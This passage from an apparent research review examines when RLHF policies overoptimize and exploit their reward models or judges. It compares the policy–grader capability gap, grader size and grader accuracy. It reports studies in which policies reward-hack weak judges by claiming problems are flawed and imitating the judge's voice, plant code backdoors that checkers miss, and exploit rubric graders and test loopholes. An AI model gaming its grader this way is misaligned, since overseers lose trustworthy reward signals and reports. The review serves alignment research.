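(b_A − b_O) + (α_A − α_O)·g + α_A·Δ.

If both players improve by the same amount, Δ stays constant, but the middle term changes unless the slopes are equal. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames the overseer's slope was steeper, so improving both equally would help the overseer, while in Backdoor Code it would help the adversary.

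In Debate and Wargames, the adversary's slope was close to zero, so Δ had almost no effect and the outcome depended mainly on the overseer's own ability. Although the framework was built around the gap, its results for these two games are closer to the view that the grader sets the pace.

Stronger adversaries did better in Backdoor Code mainly because more of their backdoors worked, so the paper supports the gap view less than it first appears to. Working backdoors from stronger models were no more likely to escape the checker than those from weaker models. Zhou and colleagues, however, found that stronger models' ordinary mistakes in problem solving were more likely to escape detection. The results may differ because a fault that a model plants on request is a different kind of error from one it makes while trying to be right.

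Engels and colleagues estimate that, at a gap of 400 points in general ability, oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is close to chance, since a judge choosing at random would be right half the time. The estimates are also extrapolations, because the models' Chatbot Arena scores ran from 1103 to 1377, a maximum gap of 274 points.

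These estimates already allow for intermediate overseers, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. Because every step has to succeed, adding steps improves the odds only when the game favors the overseer to begin with. For example, in a game where both slopes are 1 and equally able players have equal chances, a single step across 400 points succeeds 9% of the time. Two steps of 200 points each succeed 24% of the time, so both succeed only 6% of the time.

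Engels and colleagues prompted the adversaries in all four games and did not train them against the overseer. They suggest trying the framework on RLHF next. So far, it describes how a grader might perform against a policy of a given strength, but not how that changes over thousands of training updates.

### Training against a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a policy against a weaker judge. They write in their abstract that reward hacking, the exploitation of errors in the reward, "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy".

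The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model that solved competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a smaller, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. It read the question and the policy's visible solution, but not the policy's private reasoning, and gave eight independent verdicts. The reward was the share of verdicts in the policy's favor, with penalties for bad formatting. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure how well the policy and the judge performed.

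When asked to solve the held-out problems itself, the judge got 66.7% right. The policy started slightly below this level and soon overtook it. Across three runs its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined, while its reward kept rising. A policy trained on the correct answers peaked at 77.3%. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true correctness of the solutions also fell steadily.

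The policy used fairly obvious methods. Its outputs claimed that problems were flawed, took an authoritative tone and included comments that imitated the judge. The rate of imitation was about 90% by the time training was 30% complete. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The gap argument implies errors that only a strong policy can reach, but a much weaker model could presumably write a comment in the judge's voice.

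In another experiment, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, and the policy exploited it faster. The gap view predicts this result, but so does the view that only the judge's quality matters, because the change both widened the gap and made the judge worse. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed to train a weaker policy against the same judge. The sentence in the abstract is therefore more a motivation for the study than a result of it.

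*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the same limitation. It compared training under two graders. The weaker, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a reference panel on 76–82% of judgments, and the stronger, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92%. On an external medical benchmark, the policy trained under the weaker grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained under the stronger grader was still improving when training ended.

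Kenton and colleagues mainly proposed using the policy's own ability to help the judge. In their debate setup, the policy also played a critic, which earned reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy rose to 74.7%. If the gap is the problem, this is a natural remedy, because the judge's help grows with the policy. But the critic could exploit the judge too. In preliminary runs without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length.

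### Parameters, skill or a threshold

The gap view has at least three versions, and they disagree about what happens when a developer enlarges the policy and grader together.

If the gap is measured in parameters, only the ratio of the two models' sizes matters. Replacing a 1B policy and a 1B grader with 10B models leaves the ratio at 1, so exploitation should begin at about the same point. If the reward model sets the pace, it should begin later. This version of the view is the easiest to test and has the least support. When Gao and colleagues compared two policies, a fivefold difference in the size ratio hardly changed the KL divergence at the peak.

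If the gap is one of skill, enlarging both models at a fixed size ratio could still change when exploitation begins. A grader trained on limited preference data may gain little from extra parameters, so the policy would improve more and exploitation would begin sooner. With enough good data, the grader might improve more than the policy, and exploitation would begin later. The gap also changes within a single run, because the policy improves while the grader stays frozen.

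Skill is harder to compare than size. A scalar reward model cannot solve a mathematics problem, so we have to compare its accuracy at ranking answers with the policy's accuracy at producing them. Even when a judge can do both, checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so a policy could become better than its judge at solving problems and still be unable to make it accept wrong solutions.

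Kenton and colleagues' results pose another problem for the skill version. Late in training, the judge's verdicts kept getting worse even though the policy's accuracy was falling, which shrank its lead over the judge at solving problems. The skill version could still hold if the relevant skill is persuasion. But unless someone can measure persuasive skill before training begins, the gap can be detected only by observing the failure it is meant to predict.

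In the threshold version of this view, the gap makes little difference while the grader is ahead, but exploitation speeds up once the policy overtakes it. The word "precisely" in Kenton and colleagues' abstract suggests this reading. If it is right, enlarging both models would be safe as long as the grader starts too far ahead for the policy to catch up during training.

Gao and colleagues' results rule out less here. Against their 12M reward model, both policies may already have been well past any threshold. Their 3B reward model was larger than one policy and smaller than the other, yet the results were still similar, which counts against a threshold at equal parameter counts. A threshold at equal skill remains possible, because the study did not measure the skill of policies and reward models on a common scale. Wang notes that his own experiment, with only two policy sizes, cannot exclude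 a threshold either. In Kenton and colleagues' runs, the policy did overtake the judge, but they describe the judge's decline as steady rather than sudden.

### When the policy can solve the task honestly

A more capable policy can also produce more good answers, so it may have less to gain from exploiting the grader. Pan and colleagues saw this in Riverraid, when they rewarded the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible and used the game score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and earned more points by passing checkpoints. (Some agents instead exploited a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level.)

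*SpecBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern in coding agents. Strong and weak models both did well on the tests they could see, but the weaker models did much worse on hidden tests of the same program. The gap between visible and hidden test scores tended to be smaller for models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but it remained even for the strongest models.

This is compatible with stronger policies making mistakes that are harder to detect. Suppose a weak policy answers 40% of problems correctly and the grader catches 80% of its wrong answers. Wrong answers that pass the grader then make up 12% of all its answers. If a stronger policy answers 80% correctly and the grader catches only half of its wrong answers, that share still falls slightly, to 10%.

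However, the average hides a difference between easy and hard problems. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt. If the policy solves a problem every time, there is no wrong answer to reinforce. If it never solves the problem, any difference in reward comes from something other than correctness, and training reinforces the wrong answer that most convinces the grader. Honest ability therefore protects the policy only on problems it can solve. Consistent with this, *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which tested five recent models in text-based games, found that hack rates rose with task difficulty for most models and games. Developers also have reason to give stronger policies harder problems, since a policy learns little from problems it already solves.

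A policy can also learn to exploit the judge on problems it could learn to solve. Kenton and colleagues' policy could have improved, as the run trained on correct answers showed, but it learned to exploit the judge instead. After repeating the experiment with a fifth of the training problems, they concluded that learning to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning to solve problems did. They suggest that a judge may have the same weakness on every question, while mathematical skill is more specific to the problem.

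Both effects can appear in a single run. Raychev and colleagues trained policies of different sizes against the same reasoning judge. The 8B policy reached the highest peak in quality but began to decline around step 130, while the 4B policy did not start declining until about step 320. They caution that one cannot infer the cause from these curves.

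## The view that size stands in for accuracy on the policy's own answers

On this view, extra parameters help only if they make the reward model better at ranking the answers the policy currently produces, or make its scores a stronger training signal. Without either improvement, a 70B reward model has no advantage over a 7B one. The other two views become rules of thumb with exceptions. A larger reward model usually ranks unfamiliar answers better, and a stronger policy usually writes answers that are harder to rank.

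Gao and colleagues came close to this view when they suggested that reward models with equal validation loss would be equally robust. But validation loss is measured on a fixed set of comparisons rather than on the policy's own answers.

### Benchmark answers and the policy's answers

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines accuracy as the share of answer pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. This share depends on where the pairs come from. A benchmark uses a fixed set of answers, often from many different models, but during training the reward model scores only the current policy's answers.

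Their experiments show how far the two kinds of accuracy can differ. The policy was a 2.8B Pythia model, and a published reward model called ArmoRM served as the gold standard. The researchers trained five reward models on different mixtures of pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and pairs sampled from the starting policy. The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback correctly ordered 76.2% of that dataset's pairs but only 58.7% of the policy's. The one trained only on the policy's answers correctly ordered 63.0% of the UltraFeedback pairs and 66.0% of the policy's.

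Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback but low accuracy on the policy's own answers trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. Size cannot explain the differences among the five reward models, because all of them started from the same 2.8B model as the policy.

### Reward variance

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO use the gaps between scores as well as their order. Razin and colleagues measure these gaps by reward variance, which is the variance of the reward model's scores over the policy's answers to a prompt x:

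Var = E[(r(x, y) − r̄)²] = ½ · E[(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²].

Here y and y′ are independent answers from the policy, and r̄ is the average score. The second form is half the average squared gap between the scores of two answers. A large gap adds little if the policy rarely writes one of the two answers.

Suppose that a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, in order of true quality. Two reward models rank them correctly but space their scores differently, and two policies write them with different probabilities:

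| Answer | Score from reward model X | Score from reward model Y | Probability under stronger policy | Probability under weaker policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| B | −0.9 | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| C | −1 | −1 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

Reward models X and Y are both perfectly accurate, and both use the whole range from −1 to 1. But the stronger policy's reward variance is 0.91 under X and only 0.08 under Y, because Y gives almost the same score to the two answers this policy usually writes.

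The effect on training is easy to calculate for a simplified policy that has one adjustable number, or logit, for each answer. The gradient for an answer's logit is

π(y) · (r(y) − r̄).

Under X, the stronger policy's average score is 0.03, so the gradient for A is 0.49 × 0.97, or 0.48. Under Y, the average is 0.91 and the gradient for A is 0.49 × 0.09, or 0.04. Y makes no ranking errors, but it pushes the policy toward the best answer only about one-eleventh as strongly as X does.

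For the weaker policy, the variances are reversed, at 0.08 under X and 0.91 under Y. This policy mostly writes B and C, which Y separates clearly but X barely separates. A developer should therefore prefer X for the stronger policy and Y for the weaker one, but could not learn this from any ranking benchmark.

Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If V is the average reward variance over the training prompts at the start of training, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3). Low variance makes both the gradient and the higher derivatives small, so the gradient cannot grow quickly once training begins. The bound applies to the gold reward as well as the proxy reward.

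The bound is weak for realistic values. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum time only tenfold. In the Pythia experiment the variances ranged from 0.63 down to 0.11, which changes the bound by less than a factor of two. The theorem therefore explains why low variance slows training, but not how much it does so in practice.

Multiplying every score by a constant raises the variance but may not help. A trainer estimates the gradient from a sample of answers, and when the real gaps between scores are small, noise can dominate the estimate. Multiplying the scores enlarges the noise along with the gaps. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling did not change their results.

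GRPO already rescales scores when it divides by the standard deviation within each group. In the example above, this would remove most of Y's disadvantage for the stronger policy. Nearly three in four groups of 16 answers would contain no C, and in those groups the division would enlarge the small gap between A and B. Small gaps in a real reward model's scores are less reliable than the one in this example. Razin and colleagues report that the implications of their theory also hold for language models trained with GRPO.

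### When a less accurate reward model teaches faster

Assuming exact gradients, the same paper proves that a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to improve the simplified kind of policy, while one that misorders almost every pair can improve it quickly. The inaccurate model only has to score one very good answer much higher than all the others. Its mistakes about the other answers matter little, provided the starting policy writes the good answer often enough for training to reinforce it.

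*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that ranking accuracy is too coarse a measure because it treats every disagreement with the true reward as harmful, even though errors differ in how they affect training.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues compressed the gaps between the gold model's scores without changing their order. This produced a reward model with perfect accuracy and a variance of only 0.11. Over six passes through the training prompts, training on this model raised the gold reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For roughly the first two passes, training on one of the proxies worked better than training on the uncompressed gold reward, which had a variance of 0.26.

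This advantage did not last. With enough training against a proxy, the gold reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. After one pass, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance alone and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. Variance mainly affects how quickly the policy changes, while accuracy affects how much of that change is real improvement.

The experiment does not fully separate variance from accuracy on the policy's own answers. Both measures put the five trained reward models in the same order, so accuracy would have ranked them just as well as variance did. The evidence that variance is a separate factor comes largely from the compressed gold model, which nobody would build for real use.

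Razin and colleagues found that more accurate reward models usually reached a given gold reward at a lower KL divergence. An accurate reward model that improves the policy slowly can therefore look poor when gold reward is plotted against training steps but good when it is plotted against KL, as Gao and colleagues did. Best-of-n uses only the reward model's ranking of answers, so the size of the gaps between rewards does not matter, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method.

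### One reward model, several policies

In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies against four public reward models. They chose reward models with very different scores on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. Size did not predict these scores. A 2B model scored 88.4 and a 3B model 90.9, while an 8B model scored 74.5.

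The reward model that produced the highest gold reward changed from policy to policy, and it was not always the most accurate one, even when the researchers measured accuracy on the policy's own answers. High variance alone did not ensure a high gold reward either. Another 2B reward model, which scored only 65.4 on RewardBench, had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but the gold reward did not rise to match because the model was inaccurate.

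These results complicate the claim that the reward model alone determines how quickly overoptimization happens. They also differ from the gap view, because the best reward model for a policy need not be the one whose capability most exceeds the policy's. In the three-answer example, neither reward model is more capable than the other.

### Benchmark accuracy and training results in 2024

Three studies from October 2024 had already compared reward model accuracy with the quality of the resulting policies. They are now mainly of historical interest because their policies (T5, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B) were far weaker than current models. But they changed how researchers evaluate reward models, and later work still cites them.

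Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, reported that moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than the most accurate ones on each of three tasks. They used PPO to train three sizes of T5 to write long answers to factual questions, with reward models that scored relevance, factuality or completeness. They varied the reward models' accuracy by training them for different numbers of steps, which gave accuracies from 64% to 77% for factuality.

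The evidence for this paradox is weak because of how the researchers graded the policies. As graders, they used three other reward models with accuracies of 69.6% for relevance, 77.8% for factuality and 70.9% for completeness. These are within about a percentage point of the most accurate reward models under test, so the graders were hardly better than the models they were used to check. The reward models also shared one architecture, and Chen and colleagues list the lack of variation in reward model size as a limitation.

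Reward variance could explain part of the result. For relevance and completeness, the reward model that worked best gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one, but for factuality its rewards were less variable.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, ran a more controlled experiment. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Every reward model took a turn as the gold standard while the other nine served as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, the researchers calculated how much of the available improvement the proxy had delivered:

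[J(π_proxy) − J(π₀)] / [J(π_gold) − J(π₀)],

where J is the average gold reward, π₀ is the starting policy, and the other two are policies optimized against the proxy and the gold model with the same settings. A value of 1 means that using the proxy cost nothing.

Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this share under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO. More accurate reward models tended to work better, but two with similar accuracy could give quite different results. The weaker correlation under PPO fits this view, since PPO moves the policy further from its original answers.

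Wen and colleagues also asked what accuracy would predict if the proxy's only errors were the random ones of regressional Goodhart. Let d be the fraction of the rise in proxy reward that is real. They solved the relationship numerically, but it has a closed form:

accuracy = ½ + arcsin(√d) / π.

An accuracy of 75% gives d = 0.5, so half of the apparent gain is real, and an accuracy of 85% gives about 0.8. Under these assumptions about reward model errors, accuracy alone determines how much of the gain is real, but the best-of-n results included clear exceptions. With one gold model, the gold reward hardly fell as optimization continued, while with another it fell for nearly every proxy, even where the accuracies were similar. How much a policy can exploit a reward model's errors depends on where they occur as well as how many there are.

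Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, evaluated policies with human votes instead of a gold model. They chose nine reward models that did well on RewardBench. For each of 8,000 prompts, each reward model scored 16 answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the researchers paired its top answer with one of the others. They then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs. In September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing the resulting policies.

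| Reward model | Parameters | Accuracy at picking correct answers | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene | 70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene | 8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2 | 7B | 60% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias | 8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM | 8B | 61% | 1189 |
| Skywork (Llama) | 8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork (Gemma) | 27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2 | 20B | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4 | 340B | 61% | 1172 |

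The untrained policy scored 1178, and each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The largest reward model produced the lowest-scoring policy, although the bottom four policies were statistically indistinguishable from one another and from the untrained policy. InternLM2's 20B model did clearly worse than its 7B model despite being slightly more accurate in this test.

Of the predictors Frick and colleagues tried, the best was a different accuracy test, which measured how often each reward model agreed with about 16,000 earlier human votes on answers from 20 other models. Overall, they report a correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the Arena scores. The prediction improved when they gave more weight to a reward model's weakest categories, which makes sense if a policy can exploit any one weakness.

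With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 is imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95 by the usual approximation. The researchers also compared many measures on the same nine results, so the best one probably looks better than it is. RewardBench scores were negatively correlated with the outcome, but Frick and colleagues had selected the reward models partly for high RewardBench scores, leaving little variation for the benchmark to predict.

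This experiment also left out the later stages of training, because the researchers sampled every answer once, from the starting policy. The reward models therefore never scored answers from a policy that had learned from them. The researchers warn that online methods such as PPO may lead to more overoptimization and require different qualities in a reward model.

### Shared model family

Kim, Kang and colleagues continued this line of work in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (2025). *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites both them and Wen and colleagues among researchers who attribute the poor match between benchmark scores and training results to weaknesses in the reward models themselves.

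Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder benchmark, *RewardBench 2*, to try to improve the match between benchmark scores and downstream performance. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them new, and in most categories the reward model has to find the one good answer among four. Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The researchers report that scores correlate strongly with best-of-n results, but describe the benchmark only as "a helpful signal" for PPO.

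One part of the new benchmark also tests how a reward model spaces its scores. It contains questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A reward model does well if its scores differ more between right and wrong answers than among the right ones. In RLHF, a reward model that fails this test may push the policy harder toward one particular color than toward being correct.

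Malik and colleagues also found that performance after RLHF can fall significantly when the reward model and the policy aren't built from the same line of models, even if the reward model has a high benchmark score. Choosing the top reward model on a leaderboard is therefore risky for PPO.

This is hard to explain by size or by a gap in general skill, because changing the reward model's family need not change either. A reward model built from a close relative of the policy may rank or separate the policy's answers better because they are more familiar to it. But a shared family could also give both models the same blind spots.

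Better static tests may still help. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) examines how a reward model internally represents six dimensions of preference and reports that the results correlate strongly with the performance of policies trained with that model. If that result holds up, the problem may lie partly in pairwise accuracy tests rather than in static evaluation in general.

### What a developer can know before training

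This view explains why a larger reward model can fail to help, but it is much less useful for predicting whether a particular one will help. To measure a reward model's accuracy on the policy's later answers, a developer must first train the policy and reliably label those answers. By then, the labels already show whether the policy improved.

Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing the reward model on the starting policy's answers. Under best-of-n, accuracy on those answers had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the outcome, compared with 0.75 for accuracy on RewardBench's original answers. Under PPO the figures were 0.65 and 0.61, a difference within the margin of error. The best-of-n result is particularly hard to reconcile with the view that accuracy on the policy's own answers is what matters, since every answer best-of-n can select comes from the starting policy.

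The quality of the test answers mattered more than which model had written them. Accuracy best predicted the outcome of PPO when the test compared very good answers with average ones, and the outcome of best-of-n when it compared average answers with poor ones. PPO moves the policy toward answers that the gold model ranks highly, so a developer could test the reward model on unusually good answers before training starts. This test would not cover new kinds of bad answers that the policy discovers during training.

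Raychev and colleagues give a more recent example in which the reward model with the higher score on a static test trained a worse policy. They saved a 4B reasoning judge at several points during its training and used each version to train a policy to write stories. The judge's accuracy on a fixed set of human-written stories rose from 59.7% at the start to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version produced a better policy than the 300-step version.

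Reward variance is easier to measure in advance because it requires only samples from the starting policy, not labels. A developer could use it to anticipate slow training. It does not measure whether the reward model prefers the right answers, and it can change as the policy changes.

Some researchers try to keep the reward model accurate during training instead of predicting when it will fail. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that adapts to the policy's hidden states, the activations inside the policy as it processes an answer. In one case study, a reward model had learned to favor answers containing apologies. In a comparison of eight overoptimized and eight normal answers, the hidden states of the two groups differed clearly.

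### The reply that size still predicts results

A developer knows a reward model's size before training begins, so size is useful even if it predicts the outcome imperfectly. Raychev and colleagues trained a 4B policy against judges from 0.6B to 14B, then varied the policy's size as well. A simple fit using policy size, judge size and type of judge explained 95% of the variation in policy quality across 16 configurations. Each doubling of the judge's size was associated with a gain of 136 Elo points for judges that answered directly and 116 for those that reasoned first. A lead of 136 points corresponds to winning about 69% of comparisons.

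Benchmark accuracy was less reliable in the same study, because the reasoning judges were more accurate but usually trained worse policies. The fit is based on 16 configurations, with a separate slope for each type of judge, and Raychev and colleagues do not claim it would predict new ones.

Size also predicts benchmark accuracy when the training recipe stays the same. In Malik and colleagues' results, the 8B version of a Skywork reward model built on Llama scored 84.1 and the 3B version 74.7. The Qwen-based versions scored 78.4 at 8B and 75.5 at 4B. Malik and colleagues' own models scored 76.1 at 70B and 72.8 at 8B. But the pattern doesn't hold across recipes, since the Llama-based 8B Skywork model ranked first overall, ahead of every 70B model.

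Much of the apparent conflict between the studies comes from what they compared. Gao and colleagues, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, and Raychev and colleagues varied the size of the reward model within one model family, and all found that larger ones helped. Frick and colleagues compared finished reward models from different developers, with different training data, and found that size was a poor guide. A developer deciding how large to make its own reward model is closer to the situation in the first three studies, while one choosing among published reward models is in the situation Frick and colleagues studied.

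A benefit from size, even within one family, is consistent with the accuracy view, because a larger reward model may work better by ranking the policy's later answers more accurately. Raychev and colleagues could not check this because they could not reliably measure from their records how often each judge agreed with the gold evaluator on individual answers as training progressed.

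## Whether a larger policy overoptimizes sooner

The gap view predicts that a larger policy trained against the same reward model will overoptimize sooner, while the view that timing depends mainly on the reward model predicts little change. Several studies have compared policies of different sizes, but "sooner" can mean at least four things, and the studies did not all measure the same one.

### Four measures of pace

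The most obvious measure is the number of training steps before gold reward peaks, which a developer can use to judge how long to train before gold reward starts to fall. But the number of steps also depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the number of answers sampled per prompt. Even with identical settings, comparing policies of different sizes isn't fair, because the same learning rate can change them by different amounts.

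The KL divergence at the peak avoids much of this problem because it measures how far the policy has moved, not how long it took. A developer can use it to judge whether a KL limit that worked for a small policy is likely to work for a larger one. However, each policy's KL is measured from its own starting point, so 10 nats may not represent the same change in behavior in two policies.

Another measure is how much proxy reward the policy has gained when gold reward peaks. Developers can see proxy reward during training, so they want to know how large a rise they can trust. If gold reward peaks after a smaller rise for a larger policy, some rises that were safe for the small policy are too large for the larger one.

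The last measure is depth, meaning how much gold reward the policy has lost, or how heavily it exploits the grader, by the end of training. Depth doesn't measure how soon overoptimization starts, but claims that larger policies "overoptimize more" are often about depth.

The order in which two runs rank can depend on which of these measures is used. In a hypothetical example, two policies train for 600 steps against the same reward model. The smaller policy moves 0.1 nats per step and the larger one moves 0.05.

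| | Smaller policy | Larger policy |
|---|---|---|
| KL at the peak | 20 nats | 15 nats |
| Training step at the peak | 200 | 300 |
| KL at step 600 | 60 nats | 30 nats |
| Share of the peak gain lost by step 600 | 22% | 8% |

The larger policy starts to overoptimize at a lower KL but after more steps. Its decline is also shallower by the end, because it has reached only twice its peak KL, while the smaller policy has reached three times its own. (The last row uses Gao and colleagues' law for PPO.) The difference in speed is realistic, since their 6B policy also moved less per step than their 1.2B policy.

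### Smaller gains for larger policies

The largest policies in any of these comparisons come from *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024), which trained policies from 9B to 200B parameters against fixed reward models of 32B and 200B. The policies were tested on competition mathematics (MATH), programming (LiveCodeBench) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). With the 32B reward model, the average gain from training fell from 4.4 percentage points for the 9B policy to 1.9 for the 200B policy. The gain also shrank with policy size under the 200B reward model.

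The study dates from December 2024, so its models are well behind current ones, but newer comparisons of policy size go no higher than 32B parameters. Hou and colleagues call the result inverse scaling and consider it one of the more worrying limits of RLHF.

The comparison between policy sizes gives only the difference between the start and the end of training, so it can't show whether the 200B policy was too large for its reward model and was exploiting it. Identifying overoptimization requires the shape of the curve between those two points. A gain of 1.9 points could come from a policy that peaked early and then declined, one that was still improving slowly, or one that had little left to learn.

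The 200B policy probably gained less partly because it had less room to improve. Before RLHF, the 9B policy averaged about 32% on the three benchmarks, so its gain of 4.4 points removed about 6.5% of its errors. For a gain of 1.9 points to remove the same share, the 200B policy would have had to start at about 71%. That would have been exceptionally high for 2024, so something else probably reduced its gain too.

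One possible explanation is that the 200B policy stayed closer to its starting point under the same training schedule, which would have reduced both its gain and its overoptimization.

Reward variance could also matter. Razin and colleagues showed that a policy learns slowly from a reward model that gives similar scores to the policy's usual answers, and a 32B reward model might do this with the answers of a strong 200B policy. However, Hou and colleagues divided the rewards by their standard deviation among answers to the same prompt, which should have removed much of this disadvantage.

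Hou and colleagues suggest that inaccurate reward models may add noise to training. If the 32B reward model misranked more of the 200B policy's answers, training would have improved those answers less, even if quality never declined. This could fit both the gap view and the accuracy view. But the gain also shrank under the 200B reward model, so it can fall even when the policy is no larger than its reward model.

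In the same paper, Hou and colleagues tracked runs with the 9B policy over more than 200,000 training prompts. The reward rose steadily throughout, while scores on MATH and LiveCodeBench improved quickly and then levelled off. This is a mild form of overoptimization, and it occurred in the policy size that gained the most from RLHF.

### Three policies under one weak grader

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) provides a more direct test, because the researchers measured exploitation of the grader and repeated one experiment with three policy sizes. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 7B, 14B and 32B parameters to answer medical questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the answer met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The prompts, grader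 and training settings were the same for all three models.

Every 25 steps, the researchers had three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) apply the same criteria to answers to 300 test prompts. They then looked at the criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited at that checkpoint but had not credited at the one before:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credits.

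If GPT-4o-mini starts crediting ten equally weighted criteria between two checkpoints and every panel model rejects the same four, the rate is 40%. A credit counts as wrong only if every panel model rejects it, so the measure probably understates exploitation.

The exploitation rate, the share of new credits that were wrong, rose from about 39% to about 64% during training for all three policies. A policy with more than four times as many parameters did not learn to exploit GPT-4o-mini noticeably faster, which would be surprising if the gap had a strong effect.

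This rate is a share, so it does not measure how many wrong credits each policy collected, though the rewards give some indication. GPT-4o-mini's reward rose to similar levels for all three policies, but the panel's reward was higher for the larger ones, so they finished with a smaller gap between the two rewards. Some of this advantage may have been there from the start, since larger policies start with more medical knowledge. The smaller gap therefore does not establish that more of their improvement was real.

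The researchers also recorded when quality peaked, as measured by the panel's reward and by the self-internalization gap, which requires no grader. To compute the gap, they have the policy write answers given the rubric, then compare the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap shrinks toward zero as the policy learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. When the gap stops shrinking or starts to grow again, training has probably stopped helping.

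| Policy | Step with the highest panel reward | Step at which the self-internalization gap was smallest | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 250 | 250 | 475 |
| 14B | 200 | 200 | 450 |
| 32B | 400 | 325 | 400 |

The policies did not peak in order of size. The 14B policy peaked before the 7B policy, and the 32B policy peaked last on both measures. The 32B policy's panel reward was highest at the final checkpoint, so its true peak may have come later.

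The 50-step difference between the 7B and 14B policies' peaks means little. On HealthBench, the external medical benchmark, the 7B policy peaked at step 200 instead of 250, so changing the measure moved the peak as much as changing the policy did. The panel's curves were also rather flat near the top, and a little noise can move the peak of such a curve a long way. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest GPT-4o-mini reward, which came near the end of training, would have lowered the panel reward by only 0.45% to 1.81% from its best value.

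The researchers trained each policy only once, so they could not measure how much the peak would vary between runs. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, give an idea of how large such variation can be. They trained Qwen3 models on coding tasks containing known loopholes and defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploited one. They ran each of eight training recipes ten times, changing only the random seed. When they used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of the other five, the error averaged 24%.

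Around step 200, an error of 24% is about 50 steps, which is the whole difference between the 7B and 14B policies. A single run should also be less reliable than a median of five. The delay for the 32B policy is larger, but it also comes from one run. The 24% figure is only a rough guide to the variation in other experiments, because these loopholes were fixed flaws in how the tasks checked code, not errors in a learned reward.

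Deng and colleagues' results also weaken the gap view's assumption that a policy will exploit the grader's errors sooner if it triggers them more often at the start. In their experiments, a policy that exploited loopholes more often before training could take substantially longer to reach onset. The learning rate, the order of the prompts and the number of answers sampled per prompt all affected the timing. A stronger policy may therefore not exploit a grader sooner than a weaker one, even if it begins with more opportunities to do so.

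### Policies that are their own reward models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) compares model sizes in direct alignment methods, which train the policy on a fixed set of preference comparisons without a separate reward model. The best known of these methods is the original, offline form of direct preference optimization (DPO).

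DPO relies on a formula for the policy that earns the most reward r after paying a KL penalty with coefficient β:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here π₀ is the starting policy, and Z(x) makes the probabilities of all answers to the prompt sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log [π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β · log Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels. A developer can therefore replace π* with the policy in training and put the remaining term into the loss that normally trains a reward model. The policy becomes its own implicit reward model with the same parameters, so the ratio of reward model size to policy size is always one.

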